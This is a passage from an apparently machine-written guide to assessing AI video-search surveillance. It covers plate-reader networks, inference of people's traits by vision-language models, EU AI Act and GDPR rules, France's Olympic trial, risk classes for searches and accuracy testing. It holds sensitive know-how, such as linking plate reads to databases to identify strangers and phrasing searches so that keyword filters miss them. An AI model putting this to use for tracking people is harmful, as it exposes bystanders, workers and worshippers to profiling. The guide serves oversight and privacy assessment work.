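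Searches of linked databases attach names and histories to what the cameras recorded. WIRED found that OS Investigate can draw on police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It can add an owner's name, address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* had earlier used leaked audio to report Flock's work on a product that would let police "jump from LPR [licence-plate reader] to person".

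Suppose an officer types "person wearing scrubs" and gets a clip of someone leaving a clinic and driving away. A plate reader on the same road recorded the car's number at that moment. Movement records show where the car is most nights, and a commercial database supplies a name and address. The officer has identified a stranger without any face recognition. An assessor who examined only the visual search would miss this, because the search itself returns pictures and no names.

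The distinction also matters for restrictions. A query filter that blocks words about race or religion will not stop a prompt that contains only a street, a two-week period and a number of visits, even if there is a mosque on that street.

### The same function in shops, workplaces and homes

Flock advertises FreeForm to retail security teams and companies as well as to police, and says it can work with other manufacturers' cameras. OpenEye has added visual search and alerts in ordinary language to the video service it sells to businesses, according to *AI visual search enhances OpenEye web services*. Amazon's Ring sells a text search for recordings from its doorbells and home cameras.

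Employers and householders rarely have access to arrest records or a national number-plate database. But a householder usually knows who lives next door, and an employer can identify most of the people on its cameras from its staff list, shift schedule and door-entry log. The capability statement for a workplace should therefore list the records that managers can open alongside the video, whether or not the vendor has connected them.

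### What models infer about people from ordinary video

Users can search for things that no camera records directly, such as someone's job or income. The model can only infer these from clothes, objects and surroundings, and researchers have begun to measure how well it does so.

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked several VLMs to infer seven things about the person who made each video, and gave 60 volunteers the same task with ten videos each. Both models and volunteers could answer "unknown". The researchers conclude that the models' abilities are superhuman, and some of the scores appear to support this. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 76.9% of its answers about occupation right, against 29.9% for the volunteers, but it answered only 3.5% of the time, while the volunteers always answered.

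Qwen-VL-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered more often. The table gives its results on full videos. In the last two columns, "unknown" counts as a failure, so each figure is the accuracy multiplied by the share of videos that received an answer.

| Attribute | Model right, when it answered | Model right, all videos | People right, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 59% | 67% |
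| Age group | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Education | 36% | 25% | 38% |
| Marital status | 67% | 24% | 48% |
| Income group | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| Place of residence | 37% | 28% | 21% |
| Occupation | 35% | 27% | 30% |

Counted this way, people did better on everything except place of residence. This count is slightly unfair to the model, because a volunteer who guesses every time will sometimes be right by luck. But even when the model did answer, it was less accurate than people on age, education and income. The important result for an assessor is that the model did far better than chance on occupation, where random guessing among 22 options would be right less than 5% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

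The videos also differ from security footage. The participants chose what to film and post, and the researchers removed blurred videos and those showing a fixed scene with little change. A camera over a car park gives a model much less information, but its operator may see the same person every day for months, which nobody in the study did.

*EgoPrivacy* (2025) covers video from wearable cameras. Freely available models could infer the wearer's race and gender without extra training, even though the wearer's face does not appear. A search of a police force's body-worn camera video could therefore reveal things about its own officers as well as the people they meet.

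Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models' explanations were reliable by hiding the objects a model had named as evidence and asking again. The explanations matched the effect of hiding the objects fairly well for gender, but only weakly for other attributes. Models often cited mobile phones, even though the phones made their answers worse. So if a system cites the phone in someone's hand as its reason for marking them as a delivery driver, a reviewer should not treat that explanation as confirming the answer.

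In a capability statement, inferences like these belong under "users can ask", with a note that nobody has measured how often the answers are right on this network's footage.

### Limits that remain

Several kinds of limit still restrict what a user can find, and it helps to record what would remove each one. A physical limit lasts until somebody moves or replaces the camera, and an engineering limit lasts until the vendor changes the software. A setting lasts until somebody with the right account changes it, which may take less than a minute.

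Camera position physically limits what a system can find. No model can find a person who walked behind the building, out of the camera's view, and a camera mounted high on a pole mostly records the tops of people's heads. The limit is weaker where cameras can turn and zoom, and weaker still where the operator has drones. Flock's chief executive calls drones the company's fastest-growing business, according to The Next Web. Sharing footage also helps, because a neighbour's camera may cover the back of the building.

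Resolution is also a physical limit, and an assessor can calculate it. Security engineers measure it in pixels per metre at the person's distance from the camera. Under a widely used British and European standard, a human viewer needs at least 25 pixels per metre to detect a person, 62.5 to observe details such as distinctive clothing, 125 to recognise someone familiar and 250 to identify a stranger.

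*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs at distances based on this standard. It used generated outdoor scenes with one person in each, as a common type of 1080p camera with a wide lens would record them. The person stood 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres away, which gives 187.5, 93.8 and 43.8 pixels per metre. Eighteen models answered more than 54,000 questions about whether a person was present and what the person was doing. Pixel density and other imaging conditions affected the results more than model size did, and several small models did better than a larger commercial one.

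By these figures, the union badge in the earlier example, if it is 5 centimetres wide, would be about nine pixels across at 5.4 metres and two at 23 metres. Nine pixels might show its colour, but two would show almost nothing. For this camera, pixels per metre are roughly 1,010 divided by the distance in metres, so it provides the 62.5 needed for details of clothing only up to about 16 metres. A 4K camera with the same view would double that distance.

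Poor pictures make a search less accurate but not useless. In *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a text search for a person ranked the right person first. On one standard set of pictures, an existing method, IRRA, did so 67.1% of the time when resolutions were mixed and 54.8% when all were very low. The researchers' own method, trained on sharp and degraded versions of each picture, raised the second figure to 61.8%. A vendor could deliver this kind of improvement in an update without changing the camera, so an assessor should not count on blurred pictures to protect anyone.

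Picture quality also depends partly on settings. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) tested six open-vocabulary detectors on pictures with added compression, noise, blur or changes in brightness. All six lost a lot of accuracy when the damage was severe. Many operators can reduce compression by changing a setting, although this uses more storage, but they can't remove blur that way.

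A system's index is an engineering limit on what users can search for. Flock's plate readers photograph drivers and pedestrians as well as vehicles, according to BGR, so the cameras themselves don't prevent a search for people. The vendor might discard everything except the vehicle, keep the whole picture but index only the vehicle, or index everything and hide the people from users. Users can't tell from the search box which of these the vendor has done, but the choice affects how much work it would take to offer a search for people later and whether that search could cover pictures taken before the change. An assessor has to ask the vendor which it is and get the answer in writing.

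The retention period is a setting, so an agency's may differ from the default. Thomas gave Flock's default as 30 days in April 2026, and the company cut it to seven days in August. The capability statement therefore has to use the figures from the agency's own account, with one for the index and another for the plate readings.

Somebody has to build the connection between a video search system and a database, but after that an administrator can turn it on in the settings. A vendor's promise not to build such a connection does not bind other companies. Flock, for example, says that it will not add facial recognition to its devices. Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026) reports that another company, VIDIZMO, wrote to a deputy police chief in Tennessee in May 2026, offering to search Flock data and other evidence "by face, vehicle, or object". VIDIZMO's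 chief executive said that the company had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage or built the tool to export it. If it did, face search of Flock footage would depend on whether the agency can export its pictures, and to whom.

Permissions are all settings, which control who can log in, which cameras each person can search, whether partner agencies can search too, and who can create alerts. They are the easiest limits to tighten or, on a busy night, to loosen, so it is worth checking whether the system records changes to them.

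### A capability statement for one network

Suppose a small town's police department has 60 plate readers and 20 video cameras, and local shops share another 35 video cameras with it. The video cameras are the 1080p type described above. An assessor spends two days with a test account, the contract and the list of settings, and writes the following.

| What the network can do on 1 December 2026 | What limits it | How the assessor knows |
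|---|---|---|
| Find vehicles matching any typed description, on all 115 cameras | Camera position (physics) | Tried 30 descriptions |
| Find people by any description of clothing, objects or activity, on 55 video cameras | Plate readers reject searches for people (engineering) | Tried 30 descriptions on each type of camera |
| Show details of clothing up to about 16 metres away, and small badges only within a few metres | Resolution (physics) | Calculated, then checked with a colleague standing at marked distances |
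| Suggest a person's job, religion or politics from clothes and objects, with unknown accuracy | Some words blocked (setting) | Tried 20 descriptions, of which the system refused 7 |
| Watch any marked area for a described person, with no end date | Only supervisors can create alerts (setting) | Created an alert and deleted it |
| List where and when cameras read any plate, including those of 12 partner agencies | Seven days of records (setting) | Settings page and a search for the assessor's own car |
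| Attach names and addresses to plates: not available now, but the vendor sells the connection | No database connected (setting) | Contract and settings page |
| Export pictures to other software, including software with face search | Two administrators can export (setting) | Exported one picture |
| Search video up to seven days old | Video deleted after seven days (setting); deletion of the index unconfirmed | Settings page; vendor has not answered |

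The statement names no product, and a councillor can read it in a few minutes. It also shows that little of the protection is physical. Five of the nine rows depend entirely on settings, all of which one administrator could probably change in an afternoon.

The unanswered question in the last row needs attention first, because if the index outlasts the video, it would stay searchable even though the town believes it keeps nothing for more than a week.

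## Writing a risk assessment without a fixed list of uses

A capability statement records what a network can do. A risk assessment adds whom the network could harm, how badly, and what the operator will do about it. Assessors usually start by writing down the system's purpose. They then work out whom it affects, list the possible harms, estimate how likely and serious each one is, and choose controls. Somebody senior then accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

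This approach suits a closed-vocabulary detector, such as one that looks for abandoned luggage in a station. The detector affects people who carry bags or sit near them, and an obvious danger is that it will mistake a person for a bag and send guards to someone who is only resting. As a control, an operator looks at the picture before anyone goes. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of trials that France ran around the 2024 Olympics, reports that the software sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, homeless people in particular, for abandoned objects. An assessor could have predicted this error from the detector's purpose alone.

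With open-vocabulary search, the method fails after the first step. If the purpose is "finding relevant moments in video", the list of harms includes almost any harm one person can do to another by finding them. A narrower purpose, such as "finding stolen vehicles", gives a short list, but the software still accepts a search for a union badge, which the assessment doesn't cover. The assessor can therefore make the document look complete by narrowing the stated purpose, without changing what users can do.

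### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bases most of its duties on a system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) intends, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for it includes the instructions, technical documents and sales material. If a video search product's page offers alerts "when your suspect appears", as Flock's does, following a described person is part of the intended purpose, even if the instructions mention only vehicles.

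The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour or interaction with other systems that the provider could have expected. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of both intended use and this kind of misuse. For a search box, what is foreseeable depends partly on what people have already typed into similar ones. 404 Media has published police searches that mentioned race and signs of political affiliation, so providers of such tools can't easily call those searches unforeseeable. But the Act gives no method for listing the risks of a system in which users may type anything.

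Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from biometric data, recognising emotions, and monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. It also lists several police uses, such as assessing how likely someone is to offend and profiling people during an investigation. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it has no significant influence on decisions, for instance because it only improves work that a person has already finished. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

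The Comité d'évaluation thought the French Olympic software probably qualified for this exemption. That is doubtful, because the software alerts the operator before anyone has examined the picture, and its alerts largely determine which pictures the operator examines. If a vendor makes the same argument, the buyer should ask which completed human work the system improves.

Article 5 bans some practices. Police may not use live remote biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. Nobody may use a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop manager who searches for "angry-looking employee" could therefore break the law.

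The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training material. This helps a vendor understand the model, but the duties to assess effects on people on camera come mainly from how someone uses the finished system. Under Article 25, a customer who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Suppose a shop buys video search to investigate thefts, but every Friday the manager searches for "employee chatting at the till" to decide whose contract to renew. The shop is now evaluating its workers and may have become the provider of a high-risk system without installing anything new. The Act doesn't specify how many such searches would change the system's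 intended purpose.

### Which duties apply now

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in its notice *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, describes the changes as mainly new deadlines and clearer powers for the authorities, with the risk-based approach intact. Summaries by two other law firms, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, cover the changes most relevant here.

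| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | In force since February 2025, with categories added by the Omnibus |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Postponed to 2028 |
| Data protection law | Fully in force |

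One of the postponed duties requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how long and how often they intend to use the system, and which groups it is likely to affect. A town that installs cameras now has no such duty under the AI Act until the end of 2027, and whether the rules apply at that point to a system already in use depends partly on later changes to it. But the cameras will probably still be running, and data protection law already requires much of the same work.

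### Three searches in one afternoon

Suppose a European police officer uses one tool to search recorded video for "red coat", "the same man again" and "people leaving the mosque".

The AI Act adds almost no requirements for a search for a red coat. Its biometric rules concern physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, which do not include clothing. No entry on the high-risk list plainly covers a search for clothing, although using the results to profile someone could change that.

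The rules for a search for "the same man again" depend on how the software makes the match, though the officer clicks the same button in each case. If the software establishes his identity by comparing his face with a database, the search is remote biometric identification, which is high-risk on recordings and mostly banned for police on live video. If it compares only coats, the biometric rules do not apply. Many systems use learned re-identification, which combines clothing, build and posture, and the legal status of this method is unclear.

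The search "people leaving the mosque" reveals the most about the people in its results, but the AI Act may regulate it the least. The Act's ban on sorting people by religion covers systems that infer religion from biometric data, and this search only has to recognise people coming out of a doorway. A search for "Muslim men" comes closer to the ban, because the model would have to judge by faces and beards as well as clothes. The ban has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement, so a shop might break the law by running a search that the police are allowed to run.

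The three searches fall under different rules because they use different techniques. An assessor can infer little from the differences in rules about how much harm each search could do.

### Purpose limitation and the impact assessment

Data protection law handles the mosque search better, because its rules depend on what the data reveal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers shops, employers and householders whose cameras film the street, while a separate EU directive sets similar principles for police investigations. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, took the view in 2022 that analysing video of people is processing personal data even if the system destroys the pictures almost immediately. On that view, the GDPR covers building an index as well as searching it.

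PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, part of a set of guidelines from an EU-funded project, explains the principle that personal data may be used only for the original purposes or compatible ones. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, an organisation has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the context, the kind of data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Stricter rules protect data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or union membership, or that concern health or sex life. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules also cover information that reveals such things indirectly. They very probably apply to a collection of clips showing who leaves a mosque on Fridays, and police may make such a collection only if strictly necessary.

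An ordinary reason, such as a theft by someone in a red coat, can justify a search for red coats. Tracking one man needs a stronger justification the longer it lasts, because a week of sightings reveals far more about his life than a single clip.

The shop that indexed its video in February searched it for union badges in March. If the shop had told its staff that the cameras were there to prevent theft, that search was almost certainly unlawful, but nobody had to consider whether it was lawful before the manager ran it. Funta and Kohlenz's *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* describes a similar change of purpose with sales data. Companies rarely collect customers' transaction histories to train models, but they often want to reuse them for training once they have them.

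The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and names large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places as an example. The assessment has to describe the planned processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures against them. Open-vocabulary search makes the purposes hard to describe, but Article 35 allows a single assessment to cover a set of similar operations that present similar high risks. The assessor therefore doesn't have to assess every sentence a user might type, provided they can sort the sentences into groups with similar risks.

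The assessment should also cover the index, which stays searchable after the operator has deleted the video. The Comité d'évaluation reasoned that a record of only an alert's date, camera and type of event in principle stops being personal data once the pictures are deleted. An index of embeddings holds much more, so it is safer to treat it as personal data for as long as it exists.

### France's list of eight events

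France took the opposite approach and wrote the list into law. Transport companies and towns had already been using video analysis there, with an uncertain legal basis, according to a review by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. A law of May 2023 then allowed the analysis of live video for one purpose, the safety of large sporting, recreational and cultural events, and only to detect events that the government had named in advance. A decree named eight:

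- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too many people in one place
- fires

The law excluded face recognition, other biometrics and links to other databases. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each deployment for at most a month, and the operator had to update its impact assessment each time. The government also chose software that does not keep learning during use, so its abilities stayed the same.

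The list excluded most of what makes open-vocabulary search useful. The system could report an abandoned bag but could not look for its owner. The national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport company, RATP, cancelled trials planned for 2024 under a European research programme, partly because the software to be tested traced people by the colour of their clothes and their general shape. Even a search for "red coat" was not allowed. Software for searching recorded video came under a separate law on criminal investigations.

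The Comité d'évaluation found no use outside the permitted events and purposes and, as far as it could see, operators took the limits seriously. During the Games, police did not use the software to find out what was damaging fibre-optic cables at Versailles, because they were unsure whether the law allowed it. Officers watched the video themselves and saw a marten. RATP was also unsure about the law, so it decided against testing crowd detection on its own staff in a closed station. The Défenseure des droits, an independent official who deals with discrimination, raised several concerns about the system but accepted that the short list helps to prevent discriminatory uses.

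The software was less impressive. At SNCF during the Olympics, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. Another 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment and similar objects, and the company considered only the remaining 21 relevant. The software was better at detecting people in forbidden areas. RATP counted 1,222 correct alerts and 324 false ones, although only 11 mattered in practice. Cannes recorded 37,194 alarms during its film festival. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. At the city's Christmas market, after better calibration, officers responded to a weapon alert at the funfair and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a stall.

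The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the practical benefit was limited but real. It attributed the small number of interventions partly to the extraordinary police presence at the Games, since cameras added little where officers were already present. Some operators had also set the thresholds so high that they received hardly any alerts. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how useful the system would be at a typical station in a normal month.

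Even with this list, some questions of purpose remained. A detector that reports people in a metro depot will also report graffiti painters. The committee accepted that use as long as the operator had placed the camera there for safety, but it ruled out using the same alerts to check when staff arrived, left or took breaks.

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025, but Article 35 of a bill for the 2030 Winter Games proposed extending it by two years. Socialist deputies tried to delete the article (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, *Amendement N° CL7*, 2025) but did not succeed. Another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, would have cut the list to abandoned luggage and fires and confined the trial to the Games. Negotiators from both houses agreed on the security articles, including the extension, according to Sénat records. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026),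 by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, reports that in the summer of 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of a further law, known as RIPOST, whose main measures include some on algorithmic video surveillance. Anyone planning a system in France has to work from these later texts, because the 2023 list may no longer match what the law allows.

### Binding the use or binding the model

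People disagree about whether general tools need new law. On one view, existing law already governs uses, and a worker whose manager finds a union badge on video is affected in the same way whether the manager typed a query, ticked a box or watched the tape. A general tool makes an unlawful search faster and cheaper but does not make it lawful. A French case offers some support for this view. The CNIL found that Veesion's software, which detects suspicious gestures in shops, did not comply with the GDPR. Veesion challenged the finding, and in June 2024 a judge of France's highest administrative court rejected the challenge. The CNIL needed no special rule about the model inside the software. A rule against the model would also stop searches for lost children, not only searches for worshippers.

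Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that data protection law leaves a large gap. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric illness from recordings of patients' voices. The patients agree because they want to help medicine, and the hospital makes the data anonymous. It then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it on applicants who telephone. Data protection law covers the model's use on each applicant, but applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance. The law doesn't prevent the sale, because an anonymous model is not personal data.

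They propose two rules. Developers may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected, and anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove what those purposes were. Developers of models that lend themselves to risky reuse would also have to register them with an authority. They argue that a trained model gives its owner power over people who never appeared in the data, and that this power is more dangerous the less the public controls where the model goes next. A journal published a version of the paper in 2025, according to Mühlhoff's *New preprint*. They now want to connect the proposal to the AI Act's database, with different levels of registration and monitoring, according to a University of Oxford page.

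The use of BriefCam in France supports the concern about what people do with a capability once they have it. The software includes face recognition, which police services did not normally use, but in December 2024 the CNIL reported that it had learned of one investigation in which they did.

The main objection to the proposal is that purpose limitation is incompatible with data mining, which is valuable because it finds things nobody was looking for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most earlier writers took this view. They answer that limiting what the finished model may be used for makes such research easier to defend, since patients can share their data without worrying that an insurer will end up with the model.

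Their rule works much better for a hospital's model than for video search. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures that people had posted online for all kinds of reasons. The rule would forbid almost every use of CLIP if those reasons count as the purposes of collection, but it would allow every search if the purpose is OpenAI's, which was to relate pictures to words. Neither reading distinguishes a search for a stolen bicycle from a search for a mosque. Some models also can't be recalled, such as SAM 3, which Meta has already released for anyone to build on.

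La Quadrature du Net (2023) rejects both approaches. Before the French law passed, it argued that legalising one use at a time was a dead end and asked for a ban on algorithmic video surveillance.

It is better for an organisation that uses video search to attach a purpose to the index than to the model. The organisation knows why it made the index, decides who can search it, and can delete it when that reason no longer applies. A shop could record that its index is for investigating thefts, and the manager's search for badges would then conflict with a written rule as well as with the GDPR.

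### Sorting searches by what they reveal

An assessor still has to divide an unlimited number of searches into a few groups. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the details visible in a picture into four levels of severity. Level 1 covers details that identify a person without further information, such as a recognisable face. Level 2 covers details that belong to a person or reveal something sensitive, such as a name or an illness. Level 3 covers details that help to identify someone when combined, such as age, occupation or location, and level 4 covers mostly harmless context. Four questions in a fixed order determine the level of each detail. Pregnancy, for example, does not identify anyone by itself but is sensitive, so it goes into level 2.

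The researchers stress the risk from combined details, citing the finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together could identify 87% of people in the United States. They also tested several VLMs and found that even the best ones underestimated this risk, so an assessor should not leave the grading to a model. On 65 test pictures, human annotators agreed 94.5% of the time about level 2 details but only 80% of the time about level 3. It is therefore worth having two people grade the searches separately and discuss any disagreements.

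The scoring rule is less suitable for video. Before scaling, a level 2 detail scores 30 points and a level 3 detail scores 5, and the weights ensure that no number of lower-level details can outweigh a higher-level one. That may be reasonable for a single picture, but on a camera network, following someone in a red coat for a month can reveal their doctor, friends and place of worship, even though a coat is a minor detail. The score must also take into account the length of time and the number of cameras.

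For searches, five classes are enough to begin with. The assessor asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Would the results reveal a sensitive trait, directly or through a place or an object? If so, it is a sensitive-trait search.
2. Does it connect sightings of one person, or of that person's car, over time? If so, it is repeated tracking.
3. Does it pick people out by what they are doing? If so, it is a behaviour search.
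4. Does it pick people out by how they look or what they carry? If so, it is a search for a described person.
5. If every answer is no, it is an object search.

The taxonomy in *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2025), built from European and Californian privacy law, can serve as a checklist for sensitive traits. It includes medical devices and disabilities as well as race, religion and politics, and it gives pictures of children their own category, just below biometric data. The four questions also work for searches that contain no description. For example, a request for the vehicles seen most often in a street is repeated tracking, and if the street has a mosque, the request may also belong in the first class.

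### How many cameras, for how long, and for whom

The same search words can carry very different risks depending on how many cameras the search covers and for how long. Suppose each camera records 240 passers-by a day and one in a hundred wears a red coat. A search of ten cameras over one day returns about 24 sightings. A search of 55 cameras over seven days returns about 924, and a 30-day alert on all 55 goes off about 3,960 times. Only one person is the thief, so nearly all the extra results show people who have nothing to do with the case.

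The assessor should also ask what the person searching can do with the results: a police officer can stop someone in the street, and a manager can dismiss an employee. The public seems to distinguish between users with different powers. In a survey of 1,005 people for the Comité d'évaluation, 81% supported AI cameras that spot dangerous situations without recognising anyone, but people were more reluctant about cameras in schools, in workplaces and in private hands.

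The table applies this to the small town from the capability statement, where users can search video from 55 cameras for people. The ratings are judgements, and another town might reasonably choose different ones.

| Class and example | Officer: 10 cameras, one day | Officer: all cameras, seven days | Officer: alert on all cameras, 30 days | Shop manager: two cameras, seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
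| Object: "yellow bicycle with a child seat" | Low: shows few people | Low: shows a few more | Low, if the alert ends when the bicycle turns up | Low: shows few people |
| Described person: "person in a red coat" | Medium: about 24 sightings | High: about 924 sightings | High: officers may stop the wrong people | Medium: about 34 sightings, some of regular customers |
| Behaviour: "person trying car doors" | Medium: includes owners who have lost their keys | Medium: more owners, but still a rare act | High: sends officers to people who have done nothing | High for searches about staff, who could lose their jobs |
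| Repeated tracking: "the same man again" | High: shows much of his day | Very high: shows his habits and his friends | Very high: follows him as he moves | High: shows when he comes and with whom |
| Sensitive trait: "people leaving the mosque" | Very high: picks out worshippers | Very high: shows who comes regularly | Very high: reports each visit as it happens | Very high: for example, "person wearing a union badge" |

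The town then decides what each rating allows. Any trained officer may run a low-risk search, a medium-risk search needs a case number, and a high-risk search needs a supervisor's approval beforehand. Very high-risk searches are banned. The police chief can make an exception for court-ordered tracking, but not for a search by sensitive trait. If the town lets other agencies search its cameras, it rates their searches one step higher because it cannot see their case files or discipline their officers.

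When the assessment forbids a search, it should give an example of a permitted alternative, because an officer who is told only "no" in the middle of an investigation will probably try other words until something works. Suppose somebody attacks a worshipper on the steps of the mosque at half past one on a Friday and runs off in a grey hooded top. The police need that footage, but the table forbids the most obvious way to search for it. They can instead search for "person in a grey hooded top" on the ten nearest cameras for the following hour, which is a medium-risk search for a described person. Some worshippers will still appear in the results, but the search looks for the attacker and doesn't collect footage of everyone who came to pray.

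## Testing accuracy and bias when any query is possible

Under the small town's risk table, a trained officer with a case number may search ten cameras for "person in a grey hooded top". Nobody yet knows how often that search would find the right person, how many other people it would return, or whether it would return some groups more than others. A tester has to measure this on the town's own cameras, but the standard method depends on a fixed list of categories, which this system does not have.

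### Auditing a fixed list

Testers measure a detector's performance on each category by its precision, the share of its reports that are right, and its recall, the share of the objects present that it reports. Suppose a tester has 1,000 clips from a station, 200 of which show a suitcase. The detector reports a suitcase in 190 clips and is right about 180 of them. Its precision is 180/190, or about 95%, and its recall is 180/200, or 90%. The tester repeats this for every category and compares the results across cameras and between day and night. For the category "person", the tester also compares them by sex, age and skin colour.

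*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports such an audit of KnifeHunter, a system that UK police use to identify seized knives. KnifeHunter compares an officer's photograph with a catalogue of 543 kinds of knife. For the test, the researchers mixed about 125,000 unrelated images into the catalogue. Mean average precision was 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones. The lower figure is the one a detective needs, because many of the hard photographs came from knife-crime investigations and showed the knife half hidden or at an odd angle. Both figures have a clear meaning because each knife has one correct entry in the catalogue.

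An open-vocabulary search system has no fixed list of queries to test. Just 12 colours, 30 garments, 20 carried objects and 25 actions make 12 × 30 × 20 × 25 = 180,000 descriptions, even without a second garment or a place. At ten minutes per description, one person working full time would need about fifteen years to test them all.

The tester also cannot infer how well a system will handle combinations of words by checking each word separately. In the experiments described earlier, LOVO could find cars and the colour red but did badly at finding a red car side by side with another car.

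### Sampling from the search log

A tester can estimate how often searches fail by running a sample of them, just as a pollster questions only some voters. If the system keeps a search log, the tester can draw the sample from it at random.

The tester first has to define failure. In a search for a person, the town might count it as a failure if someone who matches the description walked past one of the cameras but does not appear in the first 20 results. The tester must therefore know who walked past. The simplest way is to ask volunteers to walk set routes in known clothes at known times, which also avoids running test searches on the public. With one volunteer who has a red coat, a rucksack and a bicycle, the tester can test a dozen queries.

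If 300 randomly drawn queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a tester runs 300 randomly sampled queries of one type and none fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such queries fail. When there are no failures, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. It rises to about 1.6% with one failure and 2.6% with three.

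The result of a test on a sample of logged queries applies only to queries like those in the sample. If officers start searching for electric scooters next summer, a test on a sample from this winter's log cannot show how well those searches will work.

A purely random sample also contains few of the searches that worry people most. Suppose the log holds 10,000 searches and the tester sorts them into the five classes from the risk assessment.

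| Class | Searches in the log | Expected in a random sample of 300 | Number the tester draws | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 7,000 | 210 | 60 | 5% |
| Described person | 2,200 | 66 | 90 | 3% |
| Behaviour | 500 | 15 | 60 | 5% |
| Repeated tracking | 250 | 7 or 8 | 60 | 5% |
| Sensitive trait | 50 | 1 or 2 | 30 | 10% |

Drawing a set number of searches from each class lets the tester report on all five, although each bound is looser than 1%. The tester then needs to weight the overall failure rate by each class's share of the log. Suppose 5% of object searches fail, along with 20% of searches for described people and for repeated tracking, and 40% of behaviour and sensitive-trait searches. The unweighted failure rate across the whole sample is 23%, while the weighted rate is 11%, which is what an officer would experience over a year. A council that approves searches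 class by class needs the separate figures more than either total.

The log also overrepresents searches that work, because officers stop typing ones that have failed. It can miss rare but urgent searches, such as one for a lost child or for a man with a white cane in heavy snow. The tester can ask officers which searches they have given up on, add rare cases deliberately, and report the results for these added searches separately because they don't represent ordinary use. A town that hasn't bought the system yet has no log, but the witness descriptions in its old case files are a good substitute.

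### Twenty matches among a million crops

Precision can be high in a test and very low in use, because matches make up a far larger share of the test data than of real footage. Suppose the system searches a million stored crops, of which 20 show the person described. If its recall is 90% and it wrongly accepts 0.1% of the crops that don't match, it will return 18 correct crops and about 1,000 wrong ones, a precision of less than 2%.

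- True results: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False results: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 2% of the results from the million-crop archive are right. A vendor who tested the same system on 1,000 matching crops and 1,000 others would get 900 true results and one false one, and could honestly advertise a precision of 99.9%. The system's error rates are the same in both cases, but matching crops are much rarer in the archive. A million crops isn't a large archive, since 100 cameras that each supply one crop a second produce that many in under three hours.

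For half the results to be right, the vendor would have to cut the false-match rate to about 0.002%, or one in 55,000. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-match rate, measured on ordinary footage in which almost nothing matches, and repeat this calculation with the town's own number of crops.

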